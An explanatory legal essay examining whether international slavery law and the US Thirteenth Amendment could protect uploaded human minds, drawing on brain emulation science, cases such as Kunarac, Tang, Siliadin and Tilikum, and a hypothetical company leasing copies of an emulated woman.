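# Legal Protection for Uploaded Persons: Slavery Law, Ownership and Personhood

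## What an uploaded person is and which laws are in question

An uploaded person, or upload, would be a human mind running as software. Engineers would scan a particular person's brain, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model. Nobody has made an upload or yet knows how to. Software runs on somebody's machines, and whoever controls the machines (the host) can copy it, change it, rent it out, switch it off or erase it. If the software is also a person, the host has most of the powers that slaveholders had, plus some they lacked, such as the power to duplicate a worker. Nearly every country prohibits slavery, and every legal system has rules about who counts as a person. Almost all of those rules date from before anyone had reason to consider whether software could be a person.

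Whether these laws would apply to an upload depends in part on what an upload is and how it differs from existing programs that talk like people.

### From a brain to a running program

The technical name for uploading is whole brain emulation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that produces the right outputs in some other way a simulation. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at least 90% of the original's neurons.

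Uploading starts with preserving and scanning the brain. Chemicals fix the tissue so that its structure does not decay, machines cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and electron microscopes photograph every slice. This destroys the brain. Methods that leave the patient alive, such as functional MRI, are far too coarse because they average over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. So with any currently foreseeable technique, the original (the biological human whose brain is scanned) would be dead before the upload existed, and could neither speak for it nor object to it.

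The next step is reconstruction. Software lines up the images, traces each neuron through the stack and marks the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. People then correct the errors. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome. The diagram is static, so to simulate the brain, modellers must also give every neuron a rule for when it fires and every synapse a strength. Ideally they would take those values from recordings of the living brain. Without recordings, they have to guess the values from the anatomy, and many different guesses will fit it.

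Finally, a computer runs the model, feeding it signals from a real or virtual body and passing its outputs back to the body. The scan is the inactive data stored on a disk, and an instance is one running copy. A single scan can supply any number of instances.

Several hundred people worldwide have already chosen some form of brain preservation, the first step towards uploading, and thousands more have signed up, according to epocrates' *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026). The article summarises a survey in which most physicians leaned towards scepticism. The non-profit Sparks Brain Preservation lists chemical fixation at $45,000 in its *Services*. Customers enrol through a standard web form, and relatives can use a separate form to arrange preservation for a loved one, so the person preserved may not be the person who signed. The start-up Nectome first tried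 its method on a human brain in 2018. The team began work in a mortuary two and a half hours after an elderly woman's death, according to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*.

Nectome now wants to take patients in Oregon, where terminally ill adults can obtain a prescription to end their lives. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reported that ethicists worry about consent when a company attaches a commercial service to assisted dying. It also reported preservation researcher Brian Wowk's view that declaring death at the moment blood stops flowing is a practical choice rather than a strict biological boundary. All these customers get only storage, and nobody has scanned a whole human brain at the level of synapses.

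An upload differs from a language model, the sort of program behind ChatGPT, which learns to predict text from the writing of an enormous number of people and is not modeled on anyone's brain. A chatbot trained on a dead woman's messages is harder to distinguish from an upload, because it may sound exactly like her. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss a similar case, a language model trained on one person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably invent something plausible. A true emulation would draw on the memory trace itself, or report that there was none. They explain that a diary holds far too little information to determine the structure of the brain that wrote it. In ordinary conversation, the two programs could still be very hard to tell apart. The distinction concerns only their origin and mechanism, and does not settle whether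 even a perfect emulation would be conscious.

### The science in late 2026

The closest thing to an upload so far is a simulated fruit fly, though it still falls well short of one. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of the virtual fly and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. The brain model is based on the wiring map of one female fly that the FlyWire consortium published in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that each model neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Every 15 milliseconds the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in the matching sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and turns the activity of a few output neurons into commands for a simulated body with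 87 joints. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and eats.

Eon acknowledged that its simulated fly does not learn and largely lacks hormones, hunger and other internal states. A real fly reacts differently to the same sugar depending on whether it has eaten. Visual signals enter the model but hardly affect what the simulated fly does, and Eon itself called them "decorative". Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons through which a real fly controls its body, chose by hand how strongly each should act, and left the leg movements to a separate controller trained to imitate walking flies.

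That last point drew the sharpest criticism. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. Walking is therefore poor evidence that a fly-like nervous system is controlling the body. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suspected that a random network might do as well. The grooming and feeding are somewhat better evidence, because an earlier model without a body had already produced those responses from the wiring. Still, Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the State of Brain Emulation Report, conceded to The Transmitter that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly."

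The maps have meanwhile improved faster than the models. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in *Cell* in September 2026, maps the complete wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) had announced the data in October 2025, five months before Eon's video. The map covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

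Hobbyists soon posted videos of the male fly's brain playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations and found that most of those with available source code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A connectome records how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long the signal takes, or how each cell behaves electrically. The early fly model that Eon built on gave every neuron the same settings and scaled all the connections by one number, which its makers found by trial and error.

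This crude approach works as well as it does partly because wiring varies little from one fly to the next. Mineault points out that this wiring determines much of a fly's behavior, whereas learning plays a far larger role in the mammalian cortex. That makes the fly a weak guide to the human case. An upload would be this woman rather than another mostly because of what she learned and remembered, and the fly models leave learning out.

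A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the male fly's map. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and the original release included only 104 neurons that people had checked and corrected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images for an entire brain would fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes), and they cite a calculation that finishing the imaging within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running at once. Recent work on zebrafish larvae cost around $100 per reconstructed neuron, and at that price a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

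Costs like these can fall, and AI is already reducing the labour of tracing and checking. Computing power is also a smaller obstacle than recording brain activity. The survey describes a simulation by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion model neurons, which ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, although its connections were based on statistics from coarse brain scans rather than any person's actual wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that cell-by-cell recordings across a whole living human brain will probably never be feasible, for both physical and ethical reasons. A human emulation would therefore depend on working out how neurons behave from how they look, which researchers cannot yet do reliably even in small animals. Januszewski and Jain (2026), writing for Google's brain-mapping team in *A connectomics milestone*, also consider modelling the human brain to be beyond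 present means.

For the law, this likely means the first program anyone presents as an uploaded person will be incomplete, with some settings measured and many inferred. Its makers and critics will disagree about how much of the original person it contains.

### Persons, things and ownership

Lawyers divide the world into persons and things. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or owe duties. A thing can only be the object of those rights, as a car is when a person owns it. In practice, the two categories have sometimes overlapped. Under slave codes in the American South, enslaved people could be bought and sold like livestock but also tried for crimes.

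Legal persons come in two sorts. A natural person has that status because of what it is, without having to apply for it. At present, only human beings are natural persons. The law creates a juridical person for some purpose. The standard example is the corporation, which can own property, sign contracts and sue. Personhood is also a matter of degree. A corporation cannot marry, and a baby has rights but cannot make most contracts. A legislature could in principle give an upload some rights and withhold others.

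Ownership can also be divided. Lawyers often describe it as a bundle of powers to possess a thing, use it, take the income from it, alter it, sell it and destroy it. Different people can hold different powers. A landlord who lets a flat gives up possession for a while but keeps the rent and the right to sell. So there might be no single answer to who owns an upload, and a host could truthfully say that it had never claimed to own anyone while exercising nearly all of these powers. This matters because the 1926 Slavery Convention, the treaty behind the modern international definition, ties slavery to the exercise of such powers over a person.

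### The worked case

An invented case makes it possible to test each law on the same facts. It assumes that the science works.

Ruth, who is dying, signs a company's standard contract. After a doctor declares her dead, the company scans her brain, which destroys it. Later, the company runs three instances of the emulation on its own servers. Each has Ruth's memories and gives her name when asked. The company keeps instance A and leases instances B and C to two clients, who use them as workers. The company can pause, edit or delete any instance at any moment.

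The case does not specify a country, because the answers differ between countries. It also leaves open whether A, B and C are all Ruth or none of them is. For now, "she" means whichever instance is asking for help.

The Slavery Convention and the Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution both prohibit slavery, but their drafters were thinking of human beings with bodies, so it is unclear whether either protects Ruth. If those texts do not cover her directly, she might try to become a legal person in another way. Legislatures have made corporations legal persons, and lawyers for captive animals have asked courts for habeas corpus, an order that makes a custodian justify holding someone. Some American states, however, have passed laws declaring that artificial intelligence cannot be a legal person, and a judge would have to decide whether such a law applies to Ruth.

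The company owns its servers and will probably claim the scan and the emulation software as well. The clients have their leases. Ruth's heirs may think that the data taken from her brain belongs to them, and instance B may think it is her own.

It could be hard to prove that B is an uploaded person. The company could tell the court that B is a clever chatbot trained on Ruth's old emails, and the records that would show otherwise are on the company's machines.

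Probably no one outside the company would find out. B's client sees only finished work and a monthly invoice. Ruth's family believe she is dead and have a death certificate. If B complains, the company can pause her, remove the complaint and restart her.

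## The international definition of slavery, element by element

If the company is holding instance B in slavery, a court may be able to help her without a new law, by applying the definition that the League of Nations adopted in 1926. Article 1, as printed in the U.S. Department of State's *Slavery Convention* (1926), defines slavery as "the status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership".

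The definition has three elements: a person, powers of the kind an owner has, and somebody's exercise of those powers over that person. Under its wording, exercising one such power is enough. The 1926 convention doesn't define any of the three elements, and its drafters had little reason to spell out what a person was. The 1956 Supplementary Convention on slavery and the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court keep the same wording in substance, so an argument about the 1926 text is also about most of the international law of slavery.

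### Control in fact and legal title

Both terms in "status or condition" matter. Status is a person's legal position, and condition is the state the person actually lives in. Jean Allain, in *Slavery Convention*, an introductory note for the United Nations, explains that the treaty aimed both to abolish the laws that allowed slavery and to end slavery in fact.

Many of the countries that signed had stopped recognising slavery in law long before 1926. As the High Court of Australia later pointed out, a treaty that covered only legal title would have had no effect in those countries. The word "condition" extends the definition to people whom others treat as property even though no law allows it.

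If the company that runs Ruth has good title to the emulation software, B can argue that her legal status is that of a slave. If a court finds that nobody can own her, the company could still be keeping her in the condition of a slave. The definition covers both status and condition, provided that she is a person.

### Kunarac, Tang and Siliadin

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied the definition to soldiers who had no legal title to anyone. In 1992 Bosnian Serb forces attacked the Muslim population around the town of Foča. The ICTY's summary of the trial judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Dragoljub Kunarac, Radomir Kovac and Zoran Vukovic* (2001), records that Kunarac and another soldier kept two women in a house and repeatedly raped them. Kovač locked four more in his apartment, two for about a week and two for about four months. He raped and beat them,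 made them cook and clean, and sold three of them, two for 500 German marks each.

The judges convicted both men of enslavement, which they defined as the intentional exercise of any or all of the powers of ownership over a person. They listed signs of enslavement, including control of a person's movements and surroundings, psychological control, steps to prevent escape, a claim to exclusive use, and forced labour. Buying and selling a person could also count, but captivity alone usually would not be enough.

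On appeal, the tribunal ruled out several possible defences. According to the extract in *Kunarac et al* (2002), published by the tribunal's successor, IRMCT, prosecutors do not have to prove that the victim refused consent, and enslavement requires neither a minimum duration nor cruelty. The appeal judges quoted a Nuremberg judgment: "There is no such thing as benevolent slavery." Giving B a pleasant virtual house and short hours would not change whether the host had enslaved B.

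The appeal judges wrote that all slavery involves "some destruction of the juridical personality" of the victim, meaning the victim's standing in law. The company could argue that B never had any standing to destroy. But the same was true of many children born to enslaved mothers, and they were clearly slaves.

The High Court of Australia's *The Queen v Tang* (2008) is closer to Ruth's case, because it involved an agreement and tolerable living conditions. Wei Tang owned a licensed brothel in Melbourne. Five Thai women came to Australia voluntarily to do sex work on unwritten terms. A syndicate in which Tang held 70 per cent bought four of them for $20,000 each. Each woman then "owed" about $45,000, and the debt fell by $50 per customer, so clearing it took up to 900 customers. They worked six days a week towards the debt and could work the seventh to keep $50 per customer that day. Tang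 held their passports. The women were well fed and nobody locked them in, but they spoke little English, feared the immigration authorities and had orders not to go out alone. Two of them worked off the debt, and Tang then gave back their passports and let them choose their hours.

The High Court upheld Tang's slavery convictions by six to one. Its summary, *The Queen v Wei Tang* (2008), lists the powers that mattered most. Tang could make each woman an object of purchase, use her almost without restriction while the contract lasted, control her movements, and take her services without paying what they were worth. Chief Justice Gleeson added that a person can consent and still be a slave, since some societies had let people sell themselves into slavery. Ruth's signature on the company's contract would therefore not defeat B's claim, even if it bound B.

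Gleeson also said that harsh, exploitative work is not slavery in itself. Every employer has some control over where employees go and what they do. To amount to slavery, the control has to be of the kind and degree that an owner would have if the law allowed people to be owned.

The High Court also held that the prosecution did not have to prove that Tang thought of the women as property, as a lower court had required, or that she believed they were slaves. Unlike Tang, Ruth's host could argue in its defence that it sincerely took B for a chatbot. That would be a mistake about a fact, and it might well defeat a criminal charge. A company that knew what B was but believed that the law did not protect uploads would have made a mistake about the law, which is seldom an excuse.

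The European Court of Human Rights had earlier read the same definition much more narrowly. *Siliadin v. France*, a case summary by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), describes a 15-year-old Togolese girl who arrived in Paris in 1994 with a woman who had promised to send her to school. The woman took her passport, used her as an unpaid housemaid, and later lent her to a couple. She worked for them seven days a week until she told a neighbour, who contacted the police, who raided the house in July 1998.

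The court found forced labour and servitude but not slavery, because the couple had not exercised "a genuine right of legal ownership" over her. France still lost the case because its criminal law did not adequately punish the couple's conduct, and the court held that states must have laws that do and enforce them. If the treaty covered uploads, a government that left hosts free to enslave them could itself be in breach.

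The Siliadin test is hard to defend because French law does not let anyone own a person, so no victim in France could meet it. In Tang, Gleeson observed that the European judges had not dealt with the words "condition" and "any or all" in the definition, or with the difference between a power and a right.

The European Court of Human Rights has since moved some way from Siliadin without clearly abandoning it. Its *Guide on Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) reports that in Rantsev v. Cyprus and Russia (2010) the court described human trafficking as based on the exercise of powers of ownership, without mentioning legal title. Two years later, in M. and Others v. Italy and Bulgaria, it considered whether money paid in connection with an alleged marriage was the price of a "transfer of ownership", and decided that the money could have been a gift between families. In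 F.M. and Others v. Russia (2024), women had worked under coercion in Moscow shops, some for as long as ten years, and the court called this servitude and trafficking. The guide still gives the sentence about legal ownership as the holding in Siliadin.

Elsewhere, courts have adopted the wider reading, under which the definition covers slavery in fact as well as in law. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights did so in 2016, in a case about workers held at a Brazilian ranch, Hacienda Brasil Verde. Allain describes this reading as the consensus among international courts.

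The narrow test might suit B better than it suited Siliadin, because a company can use contracts and licences to prove legal title to software, which no French couple could hold over a girl. But the company has this title only on the assumption that B is a thing.

### Control amounting to possession

The courts had listed signs of slavery without explaining much about what connected them. In 2012 the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, a group of lawyers, historians and anti-slavery campaigners, tried to explain the connection in *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*. The Guidelines are not legally binding, but the Inter-American Court relied on them in the Brazilian case.

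Their central idea is possession. An owner must control a thing to use, lend or sell it, and someone who treats a person as a thing must likewise control that person. So a court should first ask whether one party controls another as one might control an object. This control must significantly deprive the person of liberty, for a period whose end the person cannot foresee, and the controller must intend to exploit the person. Withholding identity documents or blocking access to the authorities may establish such control without physical confinement. Once a court has found possession, any further act of using, managing, profiting from, transferring or disposing of the person is an act of slavery. Where possession is uncertain, the same acts help to prove it.

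The Guidelines also tell courts to look at the substance of a relationship rather than its form. If the company called B a "service", her work "output" and her deletion "deprovisioning", a court following the Guidelines would consider what the company did, whatever labels it used.

### Servitude, forced labour and debt bondage

Slavery is the gravest of several related wrongs, and a claimant who cannot prove it may still prove one of the others.

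The 1930 Forced Labour Convention defines forced labour as work or service exacted from a person under threat of any penalty, and for which the person has not volunteered. Labour includes mental work, so it would not matter that B only drafts reports. The penalty can be psychological, such as a threat to report someone to the immigration police. But in Tibet Menteş and Others v. Turkey (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that airport shop workers who risked dismissal if they refused overtime were not under threat of a penalty. B's risk differs from theirs because dismissal might mean deletion.

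Forced labour becomes slavery only when the exploiter also has control amounting to possession. Soldiers who compel a man to dig trenches for an afternoon have subjected him to forced labour, but they have not necessarily enslaved him. The European Convention's ban on forced labour has exceptions for compulsory work in prison, military service, emergencies and normal civic duties. Stoyanova (2025) notes that these exceptions do not apply to slavery or servitude.

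Servitude falls between slavery and forced labour. The main human rights treaties ban it but do not define it, so the European Court of Human Rights developed its own definition. A person in servitude must provide services under coercion, has to live on someone else's property, and cannot change the situation. The court calls this an aggravated kind of forced labour, distinguished by the victim's feeling that the condition is permanent. That feeling must rest on objective facts or be caused by the exploiter. B fits the description rather well, since she works because the company can switch her off, exists only on its servers, and has no way to leave.

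Under the 1956 Supplementary Convention, debt bondage begins with a debtor pledging personal services, or those of someone under the debtor's control, as security for a debt. The arrangement is bondage if the reasonable value of the work does not go towards paying off the debt, or if the length and nature of the work are not limited and defined. A host could easily create such a debt by charging an upload for the electricity used to run it. Debt bondage depends on the terms of the debt rather than on control of the person, which is the test for slavery, but the same facts can meet both definitions, as Tang's arrangements probably did.

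The 1956 convention covers three further practices: serfdom, certain forced marriages, and handing over children for exploitation. Governments originally had to abolish all of these "progressively and as soon as possible", a weaker duty than the one that now applies to slavery. The Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery advises courts to consider slavery first and turn to the lesser wrongs only if they find no slavery.

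None of these alternatives solves B's main difficulty, because they too apply only to persons. The forced labour definition refers to work exacted from "any person", debt bondage requires a debtor, and a serf is a tenant. If the law regards B as a thing, she cannot be in servitude or slavery.

### The powers applied to Ruth

The table sets the company's conduct beside the human cases.

| Power | What happens to Ruth's instances | Nearest human parallel |
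|---|---|---|
| Possess | All three run on servers that only the company controls. They cannot leave, or contact anyone without its permission. | Kovač locked women in his apartment. Tang kept passports. |
| Use | The clients put B and C to work. | Tang's contract workers; Siliadin's housework. |
| Profit | The company collects rent for B and C and pays them nothing. | Tang's syndicate divided the customers' payments. |
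| Transfer | The company leases B and C to clients, and could sell the software outright. | Kovač sold three women. One household lent Siliadin to another. |
| Destroy | The company can delete any instance at any moment. | No direct parallel in the three cases. |

The company's possession of B is stronger than possession in any of the human cases. Tang's workers could in principle have walked out, and Siliadin did once escape, but B has no way to leave. The company can also stop her in the middle of a thought.

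The definition clearly covers leasing, since the Guidelines give lending a person for profit as an example of slavery. Leasing might also make the company a slave trader, because the 1926 convention's separate definition of the slave trade includes "every act of trade or transport in slaves".

Destruction has more support than the empty cell suggests. The Guidelines include disposing of a person after exploiting them. In the case of Kaing Guek Eav, the Cambodian war crimes tribunal listed the signs that someone has reduced a person to a commodity, including that the victim can be "ultimately disposed of", as quoted by the Case Matrix Network, which collects rulings on international crimes. The company's power to delete B matters even before the company uses it, because the threat of deletion pressures B to obey every other instruction.

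The definition is harder to apply to instance A and to the clients. The company has not leased A out. If she sits idle, the company possesses her without obviously exploiting her, and the ICTY judges thought that captivity alone would not normally be enslavement. She might still have a claim if the company is holding her in reserve to lease later. The clients, by contrast, use B and C and profit from the work, but they do not control the servers and may not know that a person is involved.

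The company's best reply is that an upload has to run on somebody's machine, and that looking after a machine is not the same as possessing whoever depends on it. This is fair, since a patient on a ventilator depends entirely on the hospital and is not a slave. But the hospital does not rent the patient out, and it will arrange a transfer if the patient asks for one. The company looks like an owner because it uses B's dependence for its own gain and gives her no way out. If B were human and everything else stayed the same, this would be among the plainest slavery cases on record, so her claim depends on whether she is a person.

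### Who counts as a person

The judges in Kunarac, Tang and Siliadin never had to decide this. All the victims were human.

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, courts give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. In its *Intervention* (2008) in Tang, Australia's Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission urged the High Court to use this method, arguing that it shows slavery extends beyond legal title. The method gives a much less certain result when applied to the word "person".

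"Person" in the 1926 definition cannot simply mean "legal person". Laws that allowed slavery often denied slaves any legal personality, so on that reading the treaty would have left out the people whom the law had most completely enslaved. The reading is also too wide, since it would cover corporations, and nobody considers buying and selling a corporation slavery. A legislature therefore could not bring B within the convention just by giving her the same sort of personhood as a corporation. The French text, which has equal authority, uses *individu* (individual) where the English has "person", which also suggests that the term does not mean "legal person".

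The treaty must therefore mean natural persons. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, write that the law recognises natural persons because of facts about their nature, whereas it creates corporations. The dispute is over whether the relevant fact is membership of the human species or having the kind of mind that made slavery an evil.

B's lawyers would argue from the purpose of the ban. The parties to the 1926 convention undertook to abolish slavery "in all its forms", and they wrote "person" when they could have written "human being". Courts have already applied the ban to new methods of exploitation, and the European court treats its convention as a "living instrument" to be read in the light of present conditions. Slaveholders used to argue that their victims were not the sort of being the law was meant to protect, so a court should be wary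 of accepting that argument again. B remembers a childhood, objects to her treatment and wants to leave, and no court would hesitate to find slavery if a human being with the same memories and wishes were held on the same terms.

The company would start with ordinary meaning. In everyday use a person is a human being, and the delegates of 1926 were thinking only of human beings. Their preamble refers to the traffic in African slaves. The phrase "in all its forms" describes slavery and does not enlarge the class of possible victims. The flexible judgments also support the company, because each one added to the list of things that nobody may do to a human being but did not add to the class of victims. The European court describes its convention as an instrument for the protection of "individual human beings". Even the Guidelines' example of mistreatment refers to demands that wear down "the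 human body".

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that states could give legal personality to AI systems but are not obliged to. He also warns that comparing AI with enslaved people risks trivialising what the human rights movement achieved, and overlooks the difference between feeling something and simulating it. The concern about simulation is much weaker in B's case if she really is an upload and not a chatbot, but his point that states have no obligation to grant personality still stands.

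The wording of human rights treaties helps B less than it first appears to. The rule that "no one shall be held in slavery or servitude" is broad, and the words "everyone" and "no one" are not always confined to humans. In 1990, the European court held that "everyone" in the article on free expression included companies, in a case that the Swiss company Autronic brought over limits on receiving satellite television. But a court would ask whether the right suits the claimant, and a company can publish and receive information but cannot be enslaved. Other treaties explicitly cover only humans. The American Convention on Human Rights, for example, defines a person as "every human being". This is one of the narrowest definitions of who can complain, and it binds the Inter-American Court even though that court took one of the broadest views of ownership powers.

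B might also rely on the right to recognition as a person before the law, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both guarantee to "everyone". This right prevents a government from declaring that someone the Covenant protects is not a person. It does not determine whom the Covenant protects, so B would first have to show that she is included.

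For now, the company has the better argument on the text, and that argument would be even stronger in a criminal court. Someone facing prison is entitled to fair warning of what the law forbids, and the statute of the International Criminal Court bars judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy. Judges have more room to interpret the text in a human rights claim against a state, because such a claim can't send anyone to prison.

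B's most promising route may be to accept that "person" means "human being", rather than ask for a wider meaning, and argue that she is one: Ruth, still alive in an unusual medium. But a doctor has declared Ruth dead, and there are three claimants to her name. Legal identity is the official record that someone exists as a natural person, and under the United Nations definition quoted by Alexander and colleagues, it ends with "the issuance of a death certificate". Under the same definition, a recognised authority can confer an identity on somebody whose birth nobody registered, so B could ask for a new one instead. Alexander and colleagues write that freedom from slavery comes automatically with legal identity under international law, but they also report that the law classifies existing AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. No authority has yet had to consider a program's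 request for legal identity.

### A rule that no state may set aside

The ban on slavery is among the strongest rules in international law. Lawyers call it *jus cogens*, a peremptory norm, which means that no state can opt out of it and any treaty that conflicts with it is void. The European Convention on Human Rights allows no exception to the ban, even in a war or an emergency that threatens the nation's life. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice listed protection from slavery among the duties that each state owes to all the others, so a breach concerns every state and not only the victim's own.

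All of this concerns how firmly the rule binds and has no bearing on whom it protects. A treaty between two governments to trade in human slaves would be invalid, but a judge could not use that to decide whether B is a person.

If anything, the ban's peremptory status makes it harder to read the definition as covering uploads. Under the Vienna Convention, a rule becomes peremptory only when the international community of states as a whole accepts it as one, and only another rule of the same rank can modify it. States have accepted such a rule for human beings but not for uploads, so a single court that extended the definition to B would have trouble showing that the extension had the same rank as the original ban. If states agreed that uploads are persons within the definition, neither Ruth's contract nor an ordinary statute could remove the protection.

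## The Thirteenth Amendment and the meaning of "human"

If B's servers were in the United States, her lawyers could rely on the Thirteenth Amendment, whose wording seems more favorable to her than that of the 1926 convention. Ratified in 1865 after the Civil War, the amendment provides that neither slavery nor involuntary servitude "shall exist within the United States" or any place under its jurisdiction, except as punishment for a crime. It bans a condition without listing whom it protects, whereas the convention defines slavery as something that happens to a person.

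Senator Charles Sumner proposed a version of the amendment under which "no person can hold another as a slave". According to the *Thirteenth Amendment* chapter of the Constitution Annotated, an official commentary, Congress instead borrowed from a 1787 ordinance that had banned slavery in the Northwest Territory. Nobody chose the older wording to leave room for other kinds of mind, so B can't rely much on the choice. But it does mean that any limit to human beings has to come from interpretation.

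Most of the Constitution restrains only governments, but the Thirteenth Amendment also binds private individuals and companies directly. It took effect without further legislation, so if it covers B, the company is already breaking it. The geographical limit may be a weakness, since a company can move a program to a foreign server much more easily than a planter could move a workforce.

### The orcas' lawsuit

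In October 2011 the animal rights organisation PETA and five individuals sued Sea World on behalf of five captive orcas, as their next friends. The complaint alleged that Sea World kept the orcas in concrete tanks with no means of escape, separated them from their families, made them perform, and used them for breeding. Most of these allegations would apply to B with little change.

Judge Jeffrey Miller of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the case four months later, in *Tilikum et al v. Sea World Parks & Entertainment, Inc. et al* (2012). He first looked at what the amendment's words meant when Congress wrote them. Webster's dictionary of 1864 defined slavery as the "entire subjection of one person to the will of another". He then turned to the Slaughter-House Cases, the Supreme Court's first interpretation of the amendment, which stated that the word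 "involuntary" can apply only to human beings. He found further support in the amendment's exception for punishment, because only persons can be convicted of crimes, and in Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation, which freed "all persons held as slaves".

The orcas' lawyers argued that the meaning of the Constitution had changed before, for example when the Supreme Court rejected racial segregation in schools. Miller replied that phrases such as "due process" and "cruel and unusual punishment" express broad concepts whose meaning changes with society's norms. He wrote that the Thirteenth Amendment addresses only slavery and involuntary servitude, which he called "uniquely human activities".

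Miller dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. A federal court can hear a dispute only if its order could remedy the claimant's injury. Miller reasoned that an amendment protecting only humans could give orcas no remedy, so they had no standing (the right to bring the case). No one presented evidence about what orcas think or feel. On a motion to dismiss for lack of jurisdiction, the judge need not presume that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so B might have to prove what she is before a court would hear her case.

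In *A Slave by Any Other Name Is Still a Slave*, the orcas' lawyers (Kerr, Bernstein and colleagues, 2013) call the decision's reasoning circular for concluding that animals are not persons because the law has not treated them as persons. They compare it to Dred Scott, the 1857 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld slaveholders' property rights. The charge of circularity is partly fair. Miller gave evidence of how people had used the words, but his sources used "person" without defining it, and he never asked what makes something a person.

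The judge in Tilikum also treated "human" and "person" as synonyms, writing that the amendment protects "only human beings, or persons". The difference didn't matter in that case, because he took an orca to be neither, but it could decide an upload's case. If the amendment protects persons, B can argue that she is a person without a human body, but if it protects only humans, she must show that a human mind running on a computer is still a human being. Other judges are free to disagree with a trial judge, but the company's lawyers would certainly cite him.

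### What "involuntary" ruled out

The sentence that Miller borrowed had a different purpose. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Slaughter-House Cases* (1873), New Orleans butchers argued that a Louisiana law imposed an involuntary servitude by giving one company a monopoly over slaughtering. In property law, a servitude can be a burden on land, such as a neighbour's right of way. The judges answered that Congress had meant personal servitude, and that the word "involuntary" proved it.

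They were distinguishing people from land, and did not need to consider whether anything besides a human being could have a will. B fits the reasoning better than the wording, because she has wishes and the company overrides them.

The rest of the judgment helps both sides. The company would quote the judges' description of the amendment as a declaration of the freedom "of all the human race". But they also wrote that although Congress had only African slavery in mind, the amendment "forbids any other kind of slavery, now or hereafter". That is hard to reconcile with Miller's view that the amendment's meaning cannot expand. The company could reply as it would under the 1926 convention, since the judges' examples, Mexican peonage and Chinese coolie labour, both had human victims.

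### Is an upload human?

B would argue that her mind came from a human brain, that she has a human's memories, and that she continues the life of someone the amendment protected until the day of the scan. The company would point out that she has no body, that nobody gave birth to her, and that a doctor has declared Ruth dead.

The text of the Thirteenth Amendment does not require a person to have been born, so B's lack of a birth matters less than it seems to. She might still have trouble becoming a citizen, because the Fourteenth Amendment gives citizenship to persons "born or naturalized in the United States". Ruth's death certificate is a more serious obstacle, but only if B sues as Ruth. If B sued as a new human being instead, she would give up her claim to continue a life that the law certainly protected, and would have to rely on her origin and the kind of mind she has.

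Her lack of a body is the hardest of the three objections to answer. In ordinary use "human" names a species, and B has no cells. A patient with an artificial heart is still human, but has a living brain. B's best reply is that the amendment does not contain the word "human". Judges introduced the word in cases about butchers and orcas, where they did not need to define its limits.

Judges who look for original meaning would ask how readers understood the amendment in 1865. Those readers, like the delegates of 1926, had only human beings in mind, and many judges would look no further. But the original Constitution avoided the word "slave" and called enslaved people "persons" in its clauses on runaways and on counting a state's population, even though the law treated them as property. A "person" in the Constitution therefore did not have to be someone the law already treated as free.

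*Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) points out that the framers of the Fourteenth Amendment probably had no intentions about artificial intelligence, so the historical inquiry becomes one about the general principles behind their idea of a person. A principle that no one may own a being who can reason, suffer and object would cover B, but a principle that all members of the human family are equal might not. The historical sources used in Tilikum do not show which principle it was.

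B's strongest argument rests on the amendment's purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court told later judges to consider the evil that the amendment was designed to remedy. It also explained that the drafters added "involuntary servitude" to "slavery" because former slaves in the West Indies had to serve long apprenticeships after Britain abolished slavery there. A ban on slavery alone might have allowed the same evasion in the United States. B could argue that uploading is another evasion, because the company could not have forced Ruth to work for nothing while she was alive, but now gets that work from a copy of her mind, three times over.

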